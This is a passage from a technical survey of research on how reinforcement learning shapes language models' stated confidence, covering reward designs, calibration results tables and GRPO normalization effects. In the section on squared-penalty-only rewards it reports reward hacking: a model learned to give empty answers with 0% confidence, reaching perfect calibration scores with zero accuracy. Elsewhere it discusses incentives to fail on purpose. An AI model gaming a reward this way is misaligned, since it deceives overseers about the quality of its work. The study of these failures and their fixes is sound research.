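The prompts may also help explain why confidence on AIME moved in opposite directions. Fan and colleagues' prompt puts the analysis of possible mistakes after the answer. That analysis cannot affect the answer, so the reward has no direct influence on it. Wang and colleagues asked the model to analyze its confidence inside the thinking block, before the answer, where training can reshape the analysis. If traces that settle firmly on a result tend to be correct, training will make them more common, and the model may then state higher confidence. Neither paper tested this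 explanation. The training algorithms also differed. Wang and colleagues used a variant called DAPO and, for most methods, skipped groups of responses that were all right or all wrong.

### Supervised fine-tuning compared with RL at Amazon

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared two ways of adapting a model to tasks where it must choose from a short list of options. They measured the probability the model gives to the token for its chosen option, such as "B" or "Unsafe", not its stated confidence.

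They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense. In separate runs, they trained the models to classify 500 messages from an OpenAI moderation dataset as safe or unsafe. They tested each model on further examples from the same dataset and on a related dataset that it had not trained on. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to give the correct label directly, without reasoning. Correctness-only RL, using a version of GRPO, let the model write up to 256 tokens before the label. The table gives the results for the largest model.

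| Test set | Before: accuracy | ECE | Supervised: accuracy | ECE | RL: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5% | 0.168 | 81.3% | 0.060 | 83.8% | 0.148 |
| OpenBookQA (not trained on) | 91.6% | 0.072 | 91.8% | 0.043 | 94.4% | 0.049 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.8% | 0.173 | 88.1% | 0.039 | 88.8% | 0.107 |
| XSTest (not trained on) | 83.6% | 0.155 | 86.8% | 0.068 | 86.2% | 0.135 |

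Across all three model sizes, RL gave higher accuracy than supervised fine-tuning in 11 of 12 comparisons, by about 3 points on average, but supervised fine-tuning gave lower ECE in all 12. RL also lowered ECE compared with the starting model every time, but almost never by more than accuracy rose. Yaldiz and colleagues therefore attribute most of the reduction to better answers. The distribution of confidence hardly changed, and most predictions still had confidence near 1. In the moderation tests, RL had no consistent effect on AUROC, improving three of six results and worsening the other three. For the smallest model on OpenAI Moderation, AUROC fell from 0.719 to 0.567.

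To find out why RL left the probabilities so high, the researchers sampled 64 responses per question from the models before training. In 95% to nearly 100% of the responses, the label had a probability above 0.99, whether it was right or wrong. RL can only reinforce responses that the model produces, and the models produced almost none with a moderate probability.

They then replaced the model's trace with one from a different question that had led to a different label. The model changed its decision to match the new trace in 92% to 100% of cases, again giving its decision a probability close to 1. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that the final token only repeats the label the trace has already reached. Its probability measures how clearly the trace points to a label, not how likely that label is to be right.

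This diagnosis also weakens the comparison between the two training methods. The supervised models wrote no reasoning trace, so they had to decide the answer at the label tokens instead of copying a conclusion they had already written. Their better calibration may come from the missing trace as well as the supervised training, and the experiment does not separate the two. The researchers also chose each model's best checkpoint on the test set, which may inflate the accuracy of both methods.

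Unlike stated confidence, token probabilities affect the expected reward because they determine how often the model gives each answer. Suppose that after a certain kind of trace, A is the right answer 70% of the time and B 30%. A model with calibrated probabilities picks A 70% of the time and is right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. A model that always picks A is right in 70%. Correctness-only RL therefore favors a probability of 1 over a calibrated 0.7. Yaldiz and colleagues similarly argue that such training would make even a well-calibrated starting model overconfident, but they did not test one. This pressure does not act on a number written after the answer, so evidence that RL makes token probabilities extreme is not evidence that it inflates stated confidence.

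The standard penalty for drifting from the starting model hardly helped, since the starting model was already overconfident. The penalty lowered the smallest model's ECE on CommonsenseQA only from 0.244 to 0.231. Adding a loss directly on the label token helped more. This loss trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the options when its answer is wrong, and it lowered the same ECE to 0.160 without reducing accuracy.

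### Comparison with released models

Zeng and colleagues found that released models trained with correctness-only RL had lower ECE on reasoning questions than the distilled models they started from. The controlled runs do not contradict this. DeepCoder's ECE fell by as much as its accuracy rose, and the same happened to Qwen3-8B on mathematics in Fan and colleagues' runs. In both cases, the lower ECE seems to come from better answers.

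This explanation also fits the results on general questions, where training added few correct answers and ECE did not improve. It fits the released models less well. Skywork and DeepSeek-R1 both seem to have stated lower confidence on factual questions than the models they were compared with, which higher accuracy cannot explain.

Skywork's result may be due to chance. A released model comes from one training run, and in Fan and colleagues' coding experiments, runs with the same reward and nearly the same accuracy differed widely in ECE. Skywork's developers may not have aimed for a more cautious model, and a second run might not have produced one. R1 differs from DeepSeek-V3 in more than its reward, so its result could have other causes.

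The controlled runs also measure a smaller change than some of the comparisons of released models. Qwen3-8B could already reason at length before this training, so the runs show the effect of further RL on a reasoning model. DeepCoder and Skywork are similar cases, but comparisons of DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen2.5 models with their reasoning counterparts also include the effect of learning to reason at length. Yoon and colleagues found that removing the doubts and alternatives from a trace made the model more confident without making it more accurate. Learning to produce traces that contain doubts and alternatives could therefore improve calibration even though the reward ignores confidence, but the Qwen3-8B runs do not test this.

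## Rewards that pay for accurate confidence

Correctness-only RL gives a model the same reward whatever confidence it states, so several research groups have made the reward depend on stated confidence too. Most use a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting the true probability. On questions like those used in training, the resulting models have a much lower expected calibration error (ECE) than correctness-only models and are usually almost as accurate. The gains are smaller and less consistent on other kinds of questions.

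### Why a squared penalty favors the true probability

Let $z$ be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, $c$ the stated confidence, and $p$ the chance that the answer is right. The Brier score charges $(c-z)^2$. The charge is $(1-c)^2$ with probability $p$ and $c^2$ with probability $1-p$, so the expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The average penalty is $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $p$ is the chance that the answer is right. The term $p(1-p)$ does not depend on $c$, and $(c-p)^2$ is zero only when $c = p$, so the average penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right. If that chance is 30%, stating 90% gives an average penalty of 0.36 + 0.21 = 0.57, while stating 30% gives 0.21.

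The squaring is essential because a penalty equal to the plain distance between $c$ and $z$ would push every confidence to 0% or 100%. The same answer would get an average penalty of 0.42 at 30% confidence but only 0.30 at 0%.

When a question has a known answer, the model's written answer is either right or wrong. The chance $p$ can be interpreted as the share of right answers in a group that the model, with its limited information, cannot sort into right and wrong. If 30% of the answers in such a group are right, the model gets the lowest average penalty by stating 30% for all of them.

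### Why the penalty cannot be the whole reward

A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence receives no penalty. An honest attempt receives an average penalty of 0.21 if it has a 30% chance of success, and 0.25 if it has a 50% chance. A reward made only of this penalty therefore favors deliberate failure over any attempt with an uncertain outcome.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) showed in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this happens in practice. They took a model already trained for correctness on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs, and kept training it with the squared penalty alone. The model learned to write empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its accuracy fell to zero, while its ECE and Brier score were both a perfect 0.

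Their remedy, which they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds a payment for correctness:

$$R = z - (c-z)^2$$

A right answer earns $2c - c^2$ and a wrong one earns $-c^2$. The added payment doesn't depend on $c$, so the best confidence is still $p$. At that confidence, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

An honest attempt with a 30% chance of success now receives an average reward of 0.09, and one with a 60% chance receives 0.36, while a deliberate failure receives 0. Of two answers, the one more likely to be right always has the higher expected reward.

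The size of the payment matters. If a right answer earned only 0.5, the best expected reward would be $p^2 - 0.5p$, which is negative for any chance below 50%, and deliberate failure would again pay better on hard questions. Damani and colleagues prove a general condition. Let $S(p,1)$ and $S(p,0)$ be the penalties for stating confidence $p$ when the answer is right and when it is wrong. A payment of $\lambda$ for correctness is large enough if

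$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for every } p$$

For the squared penalty, the left side is $(1-p)^2 - p^2 = 1 - 2p$, which is at most 1, so a reward of 1 is just enough.

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it fails this condition. Its penalty is $-\ln c$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. Because this penalty has no upper limit, no fixed reward for a right answer is large enough when the chance of being right is very low. With a reward of 1, an honest answer has a lower expected score than a deliberate failure when its chance of being right is below about 65%.

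Damani and colleagues tested both rules on a simple prediction game. The model saw up to five draws from a random process with five possible results and had to predict the next draw. The prompt let it give an invalid answer with 0% confidence if it was unsure. With the logarithmic score, Qwen2.5-7B gave the invalid answer nearly every time and got 0% right. With the squared penalty, it got 34.4% right with an ECE of 0.02.

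The logarithmic score did not cause a collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the squared penalty. This may be because the HotpotQA prompt did not suggest failing on purpose, and a model that tries to answer every question may never learn that deliberate failure is rewarded.

The best expected reward under RLCR is $p^2$, where $p$ is the model's chance of success, so raising $p$ from 10% to 20% adds 0.03, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. With correctness-only RL, either improvement adds 0.10. RLCR therefore rewards improvement less than correctness-only RL does on questions the model nearly always fails, which may partly explain why some RLCR models are slightly less accurate.

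### The RLCR prompt and training

The RLCR prompt specifies four marked blocks in a fixed order: the thinking, the answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. A longer version, used for HotpotQA, adds guidelines for the analysis. The model should point to specific doubts, such as an ambiguity in the question or another approach that could give a different answer, and should not try to fix the solution. It may report few problems. The model receives a separate format reward for including all the blocks in the right order.

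Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, before any instruction tuning, separately on two datasets. The first was 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with one, and a third with neither, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The second was 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, chosen so that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved each in at most 70% of its attempts.

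The researchers trained with GRPO, using 32 responses per question and one pass through the data. Unlike standard GRPO, their version did not divide each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

They compared RLCR with a correctness-only model trained on the same data, which they asked to state its confidence after answering. They also trained a classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model, to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. The table shows results on questions like those in training, along with averages over other datasets (six for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models).

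| Training data | Method | Similar questions: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other questions: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness-only RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness-only RL, classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
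| Mathematics | None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics | Correctness-only RL | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Correctness-only RL, classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR lost almost no accuracy on questions like those in training, and it greatly improved calibration. The classifier did about as well on those questions, and on mathematics it was much better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. RLCR has a clearer advantage on unfamiliar questions, and RLCR needs only one model.

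### Where the calibration carries over

The average over unfamiliar sets hides large differences. The next table shows the models trained on HotpotQA.

| Test set | Correctness-only: accuracy | ECE | RLCR: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.4% | 0.88 | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2% | 0.38 | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| GPQA | 39.5% | 0.60 | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.55 |
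| MATH-500 | 38.6% | 0.61 | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 0.20 | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.8% | 0.09 | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.73 |

For the correctness-only model, accuracy and ECE add up to about 100% on every dataset, so it stated close to 100% confidence whatever the question. With RLCR, the model's confidence varied with difficulty, averaging at most 46% on SimpleQA and at least 55% on TriviaQA.

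On CommonsenseQA, the RLCR model was underconfident. It got 91.3% right, so overconfidence could account for less than 0.09 of its ECE of 0.30. The rest must be underconfidence, which puts its mean confidence at about 79% at most. The model had learned its confidence on the modified HotpotQA set, where its accuracy was 44%, and its confidence seems to have stayed too low on this easier set. The correctness-only model had a lower ECE on CommonsenseQA only because nearly all its answers there were right. Damani and colleagues call this result spurious, and the model's AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level, supports that reading.

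RLCR differs from ordinary training in its reward and in asking the model to analyze its doubts. To separate the two effects, the researchers prompted the RLCR model to skip the analysis and the correctness-only model to include it. On HotpotQA, skipping the analysis raised the RLCR model's ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, while adding it lowered the correctness-only model's ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. Skipping the analysis also cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113, so it may be reasonable where cost matters.

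On mathematics, the analyses tended to be generic. To improve them, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on other questions fell to 43.8%, partly because the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer block. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model not to put numbers there for questions unrelated to mathematics raised accuracy to 49.8%.

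The gains from RLCR also depend on the starting model. On HotpotQA, RLCR had an ECE of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for correctness-only RL when training OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, and 0.23 compared with 0.36 when training Qwen3-8B, which could already reason at length. On unfamiliar questions, the figures were 0.20 and 0.48 with OLMo-2, and 0.17 and 0.29 with Qwen3-8B.

Calibrated confidence can also help a model choose among several attempts at a question. Suppose three attempts give the answer 12 with 30% confidence each and one gives 15 with 95%. A majority vote picks 12, while a vote weighted by confidence picks 15. Averaged over seven test sets, the weighted vote was more accurate. Damani and colleagues also added up the confidences that a model gave to different answers to the same question. Only one answer can be right, so the sum should not exceed 1. The RLCR model's sums were close to 1 on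 HotpotQA. On unfamiliar sets they exceeded 1, though by less than the correctness-only model's, so the RLCR model still stated high confidence in contradictory answers.

### Training only the confidence

A model cannot gain by failing on purpose if it is not trained on its answers. In *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), the model first answered each question, and its answer became a fixed part of the input. The model then stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and reinforcement learning updated it only on that number.

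This design makes the logarithmic score safe to use. The reward is $\ln c$ if the answer is right and $\ln(1-c)$ if it is wrong, so near-certainty in a wrong answer is penalized heavily. The penalty for a wrong answer is 4.6 at 99% confidence and 2.3 at 90%. The squared penalty barely distinguishes them, at 0.98 and 0.81. Since the logarithm of zero is undefined, the researchers clipped confidences slightly away from 0 and 1. They used PPO, the older algorithm with a separate value model.

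They trained five chat models on TriviaQA.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.586 | 0.859 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.026 | 0.677 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.533 | 0.148 | 0.598 | 0.907 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.362 | 0.130 | 0.582 | 0.893 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.321 | 0.092 | 0.562 | 0.865 |

Accuracy changed by less than 2 points for every model, so nearly all of the improvement came from better confidence. The large rise in AUROC suggests that the models already had usable information about their own errors. For Llama-3-8B, the written confidence ranked answers better (AUROC 0.859) than a probe trained on the model's internal states (0.817) or agreement among repeated answers (0.821). The probe had a slightly lower ECE, at 0.019.

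The training carried over only partly to multiple-choice questions. On medical exam questions, Llama-3-8B's ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, ECE hardly changed (0.282 before training and 0.293 after), although AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained chat models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that gave short answers without long reasoning, so their results don't show how well the method works after a long reasoning trace. To use the method on a reasoning model, a developer would train first for correctness and then for confidence. Damani and colleagues tried a similar two-step scheme with the squared penalty. On HotpotQA, it kept accuracy at 62.0% and reached an ECE of 0.08, but its AUROC was only 0.53.

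### Separate credit and confidence stated first

In RLCR, GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, so training can discourage an accurate confidence because the answer before it was wrong. For example, a model might answer a question twice, once correctly with 95% confidence, for a reward of 0.9975, and once incorrectly with 5% confidence, for a reward of −0.0025. Both confidences are nearly perfect, but the second reward is about 0.5 below the average, so the update makes that response's "5%" less probable. This effect averages out over many responses, but it adds noise to each update.

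DCPO, the method of *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), addresses this by crediting the answer and the confidence separately. In the example, DCPO would compare the two confidences only by their penalties, which are both 0.0025, so the update would leave both unchanged. Wang and colleagues still group DCPO with RLCR as joint training, because one run trains both the answer and the confidence.

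CoCA, another joint method from 2026, has the model state its confidence before the answer. A user or a program can then pass a doubtful question to a stronger model before the full answer is generated. Under RLCR's combined reward, however, a model that has already stated $c$ would earn $2c - c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, a difference of $2c$. That difference is 1.8 after a stated confidence of 90% but only 0.2 after 10%, so the model would have little reason to try hard after stating low confidence. This is a good argument for giving the answer and the confidence separate credit when the confidence comes first.

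Confidence stated before an attempt also cannot use information from that attempt, and in tests by Finlay and colleagues it ranked answers less well than confidence stated afterwards.

### Confidence in the reasoning as well as the answer

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model for two numbers: an answer confidence $c_a$ and a reasoning confidence $c_r$, which is the model's estimate that its reasoning is correct. Their reward subtracts a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

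$$R = z - (z-c_a)^2 - \begin{cases}\lambda_{\text{pos}}\,(c_a-c_r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,c_r^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

When the answer is right, the model loses reward if its confidence in the answer differs from its confidence in the reasoning. When the answer is wrong, it loses reward for high confidence in the reasoning. This is meant to discourage high confidence in an answer that happens to be right but rests on reasoning the model rated low.

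Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics problems and compared RL-ARC with RL that rewards only correctness and with their own RLCR runs. The table gives averages over six sets of mathematics problems and six sets of other questions.

| Starting model | Questions | Accuracy: correctness-only | RLCR | RL-ARC | ECE: RLCR | RL-ARC | AUROC: RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
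| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Other | 47.6% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | Other | 47.2% | 51.0% | 51.6% | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Other | 40.5% | 42.1% | 43.3% | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

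RL-ARC had a lower ECE than RLCR in all six comparisons and recovered some of the accuracy that RLCR lost on mathematics. Its AUROC was about the same as RLCR's, except for Qwen3-8B on mathematics. So on unfamiliar questions, RL-ARC mainly brought overall confidence closer to accuracy.

The reward itself may explain this, because it is no longer a proper scoring rule for the answer confidence. Suppose that both weights are 1 and that the model bases both numbers on the same information. The reward is then highest at

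$$c_a = \frac{p}{1 + p(1-p)}, \qquad c_r = p\,c_a$$

A model that maximizes this reward would state 40% confidence in an answer with a 50% chance of being right and 83% in one with a 90% chance, so it would be somewhat underconfident. Lowering confidence this way reduces ECE for a model that remains overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but it could harm calibration on easy ones.

Lee and Lee also tested each part of the penalty alone, using Qwen2.5-7B on the unfamiliar questions. Penalizing reasoning confidence after wrong answers cut ECE from 0.20 to 0.15, slightly below the 0.16 from both parts together. Linking the two confidences after right answers gave an ECE of 0.21 but the best accuracy, 47.5%. In theory, a penalty on reasoning confidence alone does not change the optimal answer confidence, because the model could state 0% for its reasoning. So the gain must have been indirect.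 Perhaps the model tends to keep the two numbers close, and pushing one down lowers the other.

### A confidence at the end or a marker on the way

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, tested two ways for a model to signal doubt on factual questions. In the first, the model states a confidence $p$ after its answer and receives the RLCR reward, which is $2p - p^2$ if the answer is right and $-p^2$ if it is wrong. Accuracy stayed about the same (34.5% before training and 35.8% after), while ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. The share of wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

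The researchers also looked at which digits the model's last layers favored just before it wrote its confidence. Before training, those layers favored high digits for right and wrong answers alike. After training, they favored low digits for many wrong answers. The researchers take this as evidence that the model already had some information about its errors and learned to express it.

In the second scheme, the model writes a special marker word during its reasoning whenever it is unsure of a step. The reward has four levels:

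| | Marker | No marker |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Answer wrong | 0.0 | −2.0 |

With these values, a response whose chance of being right is $p$ earns $3.5p$ on average with the marker and $5p - 2(1-p) = 7p - 2$ without it. Using the marker therefore earns a higher average reward when $p$ is below about 57%. This trains the model to show only whether its chance of being right is above or below that threshold, which is less informative than a calibrated number. The marker's advantage is that it appears while the model is still reasoning, so a program can look up a fact before the model commits to an answer.

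Training raised the share of wrong answers that came with a marker from 38.0% to 58.7%, averaged over six sets of factual questions. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but part of that gain is probably due to formatting, since the share of responses that ended with the required answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%.

### How GRPO's normalization can reward overconfident forecasts

A proper scoring rule guarantees the right incentive only if the training algorithm follows the reward faithfully. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that standard GRPO does not when outcomes are random. In their experiments, a model states the probability of an event, and the outcome is a single yes or no drawn at random with the event's true probability. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that outcome. The task has no correct answer to reward, so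 the results don't show whether correctness-only GRPO makes models overconfident.

The problem comes from GRPO dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. All the responses in a group forecast the same event, so they share one outcome. Suppose the event has a 70% chance and the group has two responses, one forecasting 70% and the other 90%.

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 70% | Reward for 90% | Advantage of 90%, no division | Advantage of 90%, with division |
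|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.7 | −0.36 | −0.11 | +0.13 | +1 |
| Event does not happen | 0.3 | −1.20 | −2.30 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.61 | −0.76 | −0.08 | +0.40 |

The accurate forecast has the better average reward, so without the division the 90% forecast has a negative average advantage and training makes it less probable. With the division, the 90% forecast's small gain when the event happens and its large loss when it doesn't both become 1 in size. The event happens more often than not, so the 90% forecast has a positive average advantage. A 99% forecast would have the same advantage over a 90% one, so the forecasts keep rising.

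For larger groups, Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximate formula for the average advantage that GRPO gives to a forecast $\hat p$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A] \approx \frac{p\,\bigl(r(\hat p,1)-\mu_1\bigr)}{\sigma_1+\epsilon} + \frac{(1-p)\bigl(r(\hat p,0)-\mu_0\bigr)}{\sigma_0+\epsilon}$$

Here $r(\hat p,1)$ and $r(\hat p,0)$ are the rewards when the event does and does not happen, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average rewards in those two cases, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the typical standard deviations within a group. When the forecasts are mostly above 50%, the rewards vary more if the event doesn't happen, so $\sigma_0$ is larger than $\sigma_1$, and dividing by $\sigma_0$ shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. As the forecasts become more extreme, $\sigma_0$ grows further and the bias gets stronger.

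The first test used 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true probability, chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. In place of a language model, the test used a table of probabilities for writing each number from 0.01 to 0.99 in each category. Under standard GRPO, the table's forecasts moved to 0.99 for every category above 50% and 0.01 for every category below. Such forecasts are off by 0.24 on average, which agrees with the measured expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.239. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, ECE was 0.002.

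They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from real experiments that used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disturb genes in cells. The model forecast whether disturbing a given gene would strongly affect a particular feature of the cell.

| Algorithm | Simulated data: ECE | AUROC | Gene experiments: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
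| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

RLOO compares each response with the average of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. When a forecast above 50% counted as a yes, all four algorithms had nearly the same accuracy, at 75% on the simulated data and 67% to 68% on the gene experiments. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

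Rewards like RLCR's could run into the same problem on ordinary questions. If every response in a group gives the same answer, they are all right or all wrong, just as the forecasts share one outcome. Suppose the model is right on 70% of such questions and cannot tell which. When a response that states 90% is paired with one that states 70%, its average advantage is −0.02 under the squared penalty, but +0.40 after dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The distortion should be smaller in groups that mix right and wrong answers, because the reward for correctness accounts for most of the spread. Damani and colleagues left out the division when they trained RLCR, partly because they thought it might interfere with learning from badly miscalibrated examples. Wang and colleagues include it in the version of GRPO they describe for confidence-aware training. Two runs with the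 same reward can therefore push confidence in different directions if their advantage formulas differ.

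## Why trained models keep stating the same few numbers, and proposed remedies

A confidence-aware reward acts only on the numbers a model writes, and reasoning models write the same few high numbers for right and wrong answers. Training lowers the average more readily than it widens the range. To address this, Wang and colleagues add supervised training before the reinforcement learning (RL), so that the model starts RL using the whole scale. Fan and colleagues compute the model's confidence from token probabilities instead of having it write a number.

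### The same values before and after training

Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of about 37,000 mathematics problems from three released models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Each model stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its responses, and its stated confidence clustered at the same high values for wrong answers as for right ones.

The clusters remained after confidence-aware RL. After training with RLCR's squared-penalty reward, Qwen3-8B stated the same confidence value in a third of its responses on the mathematics tests, and three values accounted for two-thirds of responses. With the log-score method from *Rewarding Doubt*, three values accounted for 92%. Fan and colleagues saw the same clustering in their own runs on mathematics and code, both before and after training.

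With so few values in use, confidence cannot follow difficulty closely. The RLCR model got 90.8% right on MATH-500 and 51.8% on the harder MinervaMath, but its mean confidence fell only from about 84% to about 75%. It was slightly underconfident on MATH-500 and very overconfident on MinervaMath.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that when a model must choose its confidence from a fixed list of values, a well-designed reward favors one of the two values next to its true chance of being right. Such a reward therefore doesn't itself encourage the model to cluster on a few numbers.

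### Why rarely stated values get almost no update

RL raises or lowers the probability of what the model has just written. If the model never writes "30%", no reward can show that 30% would have been better than 95%. Wang and colleagues turned this into a bound. They treat the stated confidence as a choice among values $c_1, \dots, c_K$. The model has a score $\eta_i$ for each value, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities $\pi_i$. Let $u_i$ be the average reward for stating $c_i$ after a given piece of reasoning, and $J$ the average reward over all the values, weighted by their probabilities. The expected update to each score is then proportional to

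$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

The factor $\pi_i$ causes the problem. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states either 95% or 30%. Under the squared penalty, the average reward is −0.63 for stating 95% and −0.21 for stating 30%. If the model states 95% in 98% of its responses, $J$ is −0.62, and the update for "30%" is 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.008. If it stated the two equally often, $J$ would be −0.42 and the update would be 0.5 × 0.21, or about 0.106. Stating 30% earns 0.42 more reward than stating 95% in both cases, but the update is about 13 times smaller when the model nearly always states 95%.

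Sampling several responses helps little. If the model has a 1% chance of stating a confidence near the true probability, a group of eight responses contains such a value only 8% of the time. Stating only a few high values also worsens the Brier score. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, a model that only states 85%, 90% or 95% has an expected score of at least 0.21 + 0.55² = 0.51, compared with 0.21 for an accurate forecast.

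The proof shows that learning is slow, but not that the cluster must persist. It treats each piece of reasoning separately, whereas a real model shares its weights across questions, so training on one question can change its confidence on many others. The low confidence of Damani and colleagues' RLCR model on SimpleQA suggests that RL can also move a whole cluster.

In the training curves of Wang and colleagues, RLCR and two similar methods lowered expected calibration error (ECE), but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to match their average accuracy without learning to separate right answers from wrong ones. On the mathematics tests, however, RLCR raised AUROC from 0.719 to 0.824. The difference may arise because these methods trained only on questions with both right and wrong responses, which leaves out the very easy and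 very hard questions that are simplest to rank. Clustering seems to limit how well these models rank their answers without preventing improvement.

### CalibSFT: a supervised stage before RL

CalibSFT, the remedy of Wang and colleagues, teaches the model to use low and middling values before RL begins. The researchers sample 50 responses to each training question and check them automatically. They then replace the confidence in each response with a target:

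$$c^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\,q + \tfrac{1}{2}\,z$$

Here $q$ is the share of the 50 responses that were right, and $z$ is 1 if this response was right and 0 if it was wrong.

| Question solved in | Target for a right response | Target for a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 50 attempts | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 30 of 50 attempts | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 45 of 50 attempts | 0.95 | 0.45 |

The success rate reflects how hard the question is, and the correctness term distinguishes failed attempts from correct ones. The average target for a question equals its success rate. In the middle row, for example, 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.60. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, the paper behind DCPO, had already argued that a group's accuracy is a steadier training signal than whether a single answer is correct.

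Equal weights also keep the target for every right response above 0.5 and for every wrong one below it. With three-quarters of the weight on the success rate, a right response to a question solved 10% of the time would get a target of 0.325, while a wrong response to one solved 90% of the time would get 0.675. In a test of the supervised stage alone, equal weights gave the best AUROC on mathematics (0.797), against 0.759 for the three-quarters weighting and 0.681 for targets of only 0 and 1.

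The target pulls confidence toward the question's success rate, even when the model has better information about a particular answer. If a model solves a question half the time, but its information about one answer implies a 90% chance of being right, the average target for that answer is about 70%. RL with a proper scoring rule can later correct this, since the expected reward is highest when the model states 90%.

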